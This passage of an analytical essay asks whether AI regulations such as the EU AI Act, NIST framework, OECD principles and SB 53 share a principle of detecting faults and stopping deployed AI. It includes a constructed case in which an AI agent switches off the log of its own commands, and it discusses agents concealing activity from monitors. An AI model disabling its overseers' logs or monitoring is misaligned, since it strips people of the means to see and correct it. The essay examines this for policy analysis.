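2. **It rules something out.** "AI should be trustworthy" fails here, because the seller of a triage tool that nobody can stop could still call the tool trustworthy.
3. **It gives like verdicts on like facts, or explains the difference.** If one hospital must suspend a faulty tool and another need not, the principle has to identify a relevant difference between them.

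Rules can differ and still meet the last condition. Speed limits, for example, vary from country to country, but the danger of speed can explain each of them. A limit that applied only to red cars would need a different explanation.

### A candidate and two rivals

The best candidate for a shared principle is that whoever deploys AI must remain able to detect when it is going wrong, and someone accountable must be able to limit, stop or undo its use.

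A reader could predict logs, monitoring plans and incident reports from the first half of the candidate principle, and overrides, repairs, recalls and shutdown switches from the second. The second half also implies that the law would make a provider, a deployer or an official responsible for these measures. The principle would prohibit selling a triage tool that can't be stopped. It would also prohibit a benefits office from dismissing the caseworkers it would need if its system failed, because the office can't realistically stop the system if doing so leaves families without money. The AI Act does not require such a fallback, so the principle goes further than the texts.

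Read strictly, the principle also seems to forbid publishing model weights, which the AI Act allows, because a developer can't stop other people's copies. The words "whoever puts AI to use" remove part of this conflict, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model can monitor it and switch it off. The conflict remains when a criminal downloads the same model, because nobody accountable can stop that copy.

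One rival principle is that whoever has the power to act has the duty to act. It explains who has which duty better than the candidate principle does. The hospital can suspend the triage tool, so Article 26 requires it to, and the software firm can repair the tool for every customer, so Article 20 requires it to. But the rival principle can't explain a duty to create a power. Under it, a developer without a shutdown switch would owe nothing because it couldn't shut anything down, yet the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to maintain a switch. The rival principle also implies duties that don't exist. OpenAI could have warned Australia about the Medicare breach long before September, but no AI rule clearly required it to.

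The other rival principle is that the response should be proportionate to the risk. This explains much of the frameworks' scope, including the AI Act's high-risk list, the compute thresholds and the proposals for graduated shutdowns. But it does not predict what kind of response the law will require. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could also be proportionate, and neither involves a stop button. The frameworks also measure risk so differently that the same system can call for several "proportionate" responses. Dhiman points out that a system may be high-risk under the AI Act while an assessment under the NIST framework finds only a modest remaining risk, or the reverse. He advises companies to record both results rather than average them.

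The candidate principle therefore explains what the duties consist of, while its rivals explain who bears them and how heavy they are. Combining all three fits the texts best. But because the three have no fixed weights, a defender could make the combination fit almost any statute, so it would rule out much less than the candidate does alone.

### The argument for a common aim

The argument for the candidate has three premises:

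1. The frameworks pair a way to detect that AI is going wrong with a way to respond.
2. Detection and response are each useless without the other.
3. A common aim is the best explanation of the pairing.

The AI Act pairs the two for high-risk systems, and M-25-21 does so for federal agencies' high-impact uses. The Code of Practice pairs them for systemic risk, and China's Interim Measures do so for unlawful content. The NIST framework recommends both.

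Other texts include either incident reporting or the power to stop a model, but not both. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents but give no official the power to stop a model. Commerce stopped two models with the June order, but it had no reporting requirement to rely on and learned of the jailbreak only because Amazon chose to tell the government.

A defender of the first premise can reply that a jurisdiction should be judged by more than a single statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses each of eight jurisdictions by all its official instruments, because looking only at the best-known document can miss strengths and gaps elsewhere. California's instruments include the general law under which its attorney general is suing OpenAI, and that suit could end in an order to change how the company works.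 However, a lawsuit is a slow way to stop an agent. The reply would also make the premise true of almost any government, since almost all have a court that can order somebody to stop something.

California's history is better evidence, though it is mixed. After Governor Newsom's veto in 2024, legislators kept the reporting requirement and left out the shutdown requirement, so they had considered having both and rejected it. Two years later, after agents had broken into other companies' systems, Newsom's administration recommended adding the shutdown requirement. The state seems to have learned that it needs both, but this is one case, and the legislature has not acted yet. The first premise describes most frameworks, but not all.

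A little arithmetic makes the second premise easier to judge. If people detect a share *d* of harmful faults in time and can stop a share *r* of those, they prevent *d* × *r* of the harm. With *d* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.8, they prevent 48 per cent. If either share is zero, they prevent nothing. Raising one share also prevents more harm when the other is higher. Raising *d* from 0.6 to 0.7 prevents 8 more faults in every 100 when *r* is 0.8, but only 1 more when *r* is 0.1.

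"Useless" is still too strong. When a report comes too late to stop any harm, other developers can still learn from it and victims can claim compensation. Some limits also work without anyone detecting a fault, such as a spending cap that blocks a ruinous order by a purchasing agent. The premise holds only for harm that is still under way and that no built-in limit prevents.

That narrower version is enough for the argument, since most post-deployment control deals with this kind of harm. It also makes SB 53 easier to defend, because a state that mainly wants evidence about what frontier models do can reasonably begin by requiring reports.

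The third premise is the weakest. One objection is that the same pairing exists for drugs and aircraft. Doctors report side effects, and regulators can withdraw a drug. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) models its proposed AI controls on those in aviation and medical devices, and mentions circuit breakers and fail-safe mechanisms as examples of what engineers in those fields have developed.

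This objection is weaker than it seems. The three conditions don't require the principle to be special to AI, and a principle that also explains the rules for drugs and aircraft has more support. But AI does change the principle in one respect. A drug can't suppress reports of its side effects, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's computers may be able to switch off the log of its own actions. For AI, the candidate principle therefore also needs to require that the means of learning what the system does and stopping it are out of the system's reach. Legislators had no reason to include this in laws for ordinary products.

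### Where the shared wording came from

The other objection to the third premise is that the frameworks resemble one another because their drafters copied. If five texts are based on one, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single text would.

The copying is easy to follow in the American texts. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. That December, President Trump's Executive Order 13960 gave civilian agencies a similar instruction and added the verb "supersede". In 2023 NIST used the same three verbs and set almost the same condition for acting.

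| Text | What people must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense principles, February 2020 | Disengage or deactivate | Unintended behaviour |
| Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | Supersede, disengage or deactivate | Results inconsistent with the intended use or with the order |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4, January 2023 | Supersede, disengage or deactivate | Results inconsistent with the intended use |
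| OECD AI Principles, as revised in May 2024 | Override, repair or decommission safely | Risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour |

The OECD principles are the oldest of the four, but the 2019 version had no clause on switching a system off. It asked for safe and robust systems and for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The OECD added a shutdown clause in 2024, after NIST had published its framework, and used different verbs.

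Drafters who copy a phrase can still change what it requires. Here, the conditions that trigger intervention changed more than the verbs that describe it. Suppose an employer deliberately sets a hiring tool to favour men. The tool's results are consistent with its intended use, so MANAGE 2.4 does not call for switching it off, though other parts of the NIST framework deal with bias. The OECD's clause would apply, because the harm to women is undue whatever the employer intended.

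Copying explains much of the American wording but not the EU or Chinese requirements. The EU took withdrawal and recall from its law on physical products, and the "stop button" in Article 14 appeared earlier in a 2019 checklist by the Commission's expert group on AI. China's duty to stop generating unlawful content fits its existing system of internet regulation. Detection and response thus appear together in at least three bodies of law that were not simply copied from one another.

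A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the frameworks share an aim. The Pentagon wanted weapons and other military systems to stay under human control, the EU wanted to protect people from unsafe products, and China wanted to keep unlawful content off the internet. The frameworks may share a mechanism, in which someone compares a system with a standard and corrects it when it departs from it, but the standard differs from one framework to the next.

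The candidate principle has this gap because it does not define "going wrong". Suppose a chatbot in Shanghai gives an accurate answer that Chinese law forbids. The chatbot has gone wrong under the Interim Measures, and its provider must correct it, but it is working well if judged by accuracy. The principle is consistent with both verdicts, so it can't settle the case without a standard for what counts as going wrong. The requirements therefore share only the aim of keeping AI correctable by whoever is in charge of it, which is less than the third premise suggests.

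### Two cases run through the frameworks

Even a thin principle should produce recognisable results, and two constructed cases show how far it does.

In the first case, an employer uses a CV-screening tool that initially passes 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women on to an interview. Six months later, it still passes 30 per cent of the men but only 18 per cent of the women, although the applicants are as well qualified as before.

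In the second, a software company uses an agent that runs on a frontier developer's servers. The company asks the agent to cut storage costs, and the agent switches off the log of its own commands. It then continues working, and nobody suffers any harm.

| Framework | CV tool that rejects more women | Agent that switches off its own log |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (hiring tools from December 2027) | Provider must correct or withdraw a tool that breaches the Act; employer must suspend a tool that may present a risk; a breach of fundamental-rights law must be reported | None, unless the agent has a high-risk use |
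| AI Act, models with systemic risk | None | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risk; no report without serious harm |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | None | Signatory must watch for loss of control and act if the risk is unacceptable |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Monitor, then repair or deactivate | Monitor behaviour, then repair or deactivate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Correct the fault if it breaks a requirement, including the organisation's own | Restore the log; no duty to stop the agent |
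| OECD principles (not binding) | Be able to override, repair or decommission | The same |
| M-25-21 | Agency must fix the tool or stop using it, if it uses the tool for hiring and the use is high-impact | The same, but only in a high-impact use |
| SB 53 | None | Developer must follow its own framework; must report only a deception that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Report only if the event meets the narrow definition of a safety incident |
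| China's Interim Measures | None, because the tool is not a service to the public | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Advice on discrimination | Advice on loss of control |
| Companies' frontier safety policies | None | Possibly an investigation or an entry in a risk report; no commitment to stop the agent |

The AI Act, the NIST framework and M-25-21 all cover the CV tool and lead to the same practical advice, which is to find out why the tool treats women differently and to repair it or stop using it. They differ in how binding that advice is. No employer in the EU currently has these duties under the AI Act, although equality law already forbids the discrimination.

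The agreement weakens when the same tool is used in different jurisdictions. In 2028 a company in Lyon would have to suspend it, and a US federal agency would have to fix it or stop using it. A private employer in an American state without its own law on AI in hiring would have no duty under any of the frameworks in the table, only under general discrimination law. In all three cases the tool has the same effect on applicants, the risk is the same, and the employer has the same power to switch the tool off. Neither the candidate principle nor its rivals explains the difference, which comes from where each legislature's authority ends and what it chose to regulate.

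The second case is stronger evidence against the candidate principle. By switching off the log, the agent removed the company's means of learning that something is going wrong, which is the first thing the principle protects. No binding rule clearly requires anyone to stop the agent or even to tell the customer, although the principle would lead one to expect the strictest response here. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to addressing the problem because it requires event logs while a system is in use, but switching the log back on would be enough to comply.

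Proportion to risk explains part of this. The CV tool has already harmed people, and the agent hasn't harmed anyone. The explanation also fits a version of the case where the agent behaves the same way but the stakes are higher. If it ran a hospital's triage, the high-risk rules on logs would apply, and switching the log off would put the hospital in breach.

Low risk is a poor reason to do nothing about a missing log, because the company would need the log to see that the risk had risen. It is more likely that legislators wrote most of these rules for products that don't interfere with their own inspection. Prabhakar and colleagues also observe that existing policies often do not directly address authority, monitoring and intervention for agents that act before a person reviews the result.

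The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap, because it counts concealment from a monitor as grounds for a shutdown order. But it is unclear whether this would cover an agent that switches off a log to save storage and admits it when asked. Neither the bill nor the wider definition of safety incidents that Newsom asked his officials to consider is law, but both suggest that lawmakers are moving towards the candidate principle.

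### What a mapping between frameworks can show

The crosswalks that compliance teams use could look like proof of a common principle. Dhiman finds the same five expectations in the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001: attention to the whole life cycle, risk management, documentation, human oversight and responsibility for suppliers. He sorts their duties into eight domains that he expects to stay stable as deadlines change. In his example of a bank's credit-scoring system, one set of documents, including bias tests and decision logs, serves all three frameworks.

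Even so, he does not treat the three as interchangeable. An entry in his table means that a control is relevant to a clause, but two clauses are equivalent only if satisfying either one always satisfies the other.

The CV tool's failures reveal more than its successes about how the requirements differ. As long as the tool passes equal shares of men and women, the same monthly bias report can satisfy an inspector, an auditor and a risk manager. When the women's share falls to 18 per cent, the report has different consequences under each framework. Once the AI Act applies, the employer must suspend a tool that may present a risk. An ISO auditor asks whether the company recorded the failure and dealt with it. A risk manager who follows NIST weighs the problem against others and decides what to do first.

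Software can make the confusion worse. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that travels with an AI agent and lists what it may do, what it may not do and when it must ask a person. The file contains references to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, including Article 72, and a program checks that each category has at least one reference. This check can confirm that the file cites Article 72, but not that the provider's monitoring would satisfy it. One advantage of the format is that every file must include at least one measure whose breach triggers an audit or an escalation, since Article 72 itself contains no such threshold.

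Some mappings link controls to principles instead of to other frameworks. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* sets out part of a scheme with 37 principles and matches common controls on agents to them. It matches logging to accountability, safety and security; kill switches to human-centred design and safety; and human approval of sensitive actions to human-centred design, safety and fundamental rights. Safety is matched to five of the six types of control, but it fails the condition that a principle must rule something out. The scheme describes safety as, among other things, preventing harm across an application's life, and almost any precaution would fit that description. One control can also serve several principles, so two legislatures that both require a kill switch may want it for different reasons.

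### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a name for situations like this. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people agree on something without agreeing on the theory behind it. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes agreements at three levels:

- **A general principle.** People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators create an agency by agreeing that its rules must be "reasonable", and leave it to others to decide what that means.
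- **A mid-level principle.** People agree that the government may restrict speech only if there is a clear and present danger. They disagree both about why and about which speeches qualify.
- **A particular outcome, with a narrow reason for it.** Some people want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, others for the stability of nature or for the medicines it may yield. All of them support the same protection.

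An official may care about equality, an employer about losing good candidates and a government agency about lawsuits, but all of them want the CV tool repaired, so they agree on the outcome. For the agent that switches off its log, the agreement covers only the general idea that people should oversee AI. The word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act also partly reflects this kind of general agreement, because legislators left much of its meaning to standards bodies.

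Sunstein presents such agreements as a challenge to those who think that an area of law reflects a general theory. The challenge applies well here, because the frameworks can overlap on the CV tool without any theory. His defence of these agreements applies less well, because he writes mainly about judges, who must decide many cases quickly, together with colleagues whose values they may not share. He accepts that abstract ideas have a larger place in democratic politics, and a legislature that has spent three years on a statute has less excuse than a judge for leaving its main terms open.

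Research on AI ethics found the same pattern before most of these laws existed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The guidelines differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, who they applied to and how to put them into practice. For transparency, some recommended that companies publish source code, while others recommended that they explain a system's limitations or disclose that they were using AI.

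The eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified include neither oversight nor the ability to stop a system. The nearest items are "reversibility" and "redress", which they counted under justice and fairness. They were looking for values, and a stop button is a means, so its absence from the list doesn't show that the guidelines ignored it. But it suggests that in 2019 few people thought of post-deployment control as a principle in its own right.

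Brent Mittelstadt explained in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) why agreement on principles may change little. AI guidelines had come to resemble medical ethics, which also starts from a few broad principles. But doctors have a common aim in the patient's health, a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing bodies and courts that hold them to account. AI developers lacked all of these. The gap in accountability has since narrowed, because California and the Commission can now penalise some developers. A common aim is harder to create by law. A hospital and the company that sells it a triage tool may agree that someone must be able to stop the tool, and still disagree about whether last week's errors were bad enough to justify stopping it.

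The statements that followed the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 are a recent example of agreement in general terms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he spoke of "major" military actions, a much smaller group. China's official account doesn't mention an agreement on this point. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not limit this to military uses. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning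 that regulation could hamper innovation.

Bessent's version rules out only major operations that AI launches alone. A commander who approved a launch and then stopped supervising the operation would still comply. Xi's version covers far more systems but forbids nothing that an inspector could identify. Neither version covers how anyone would learn that a system was going wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

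Such statements may still be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions, because it lets people who disagree about particular cases sign the same document. "Human control" might likewise give American and Chinese officials a phrase to start from. But courts spend decades interpreting a constitution, and no court or other body is responsible for interpreting a remark in an interview.

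*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy and names the use of military AI as an area where people with different worries could support the same rules. It also warns of three dangers. An agreement may break down without warning because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. It may also rest on a vague phrase, such as a call for developers to ensure responsible AI. Stix and Maas consider this the worst result because it hides the disagreement without producing any action.

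The June order illustrates the first danger. Someone who wants a shutdown power to protect the public and someone who wants it to keep technology from rivals could both have supported a "kill switch" in May. They would have disagreed in June, when the government cut off foreign engineers who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree on an abstraction often move to something more particular. The case of the agent that switched off its log suggests a rule of this kind: no AI system may change the log or stop mechanism that its overseers rely on unless one of them approves the change first. The Chinese government could accept this rule for the sake of public order, the EU for fundamental rights, the United States for national security, and a company to know what its product is doing. The rule is definite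 enough that an engineer could test whether a system obeys it. But agents that maintain computer systems routinely change log settings, so the rule would slow them down and could give their overseers approval fatigue.
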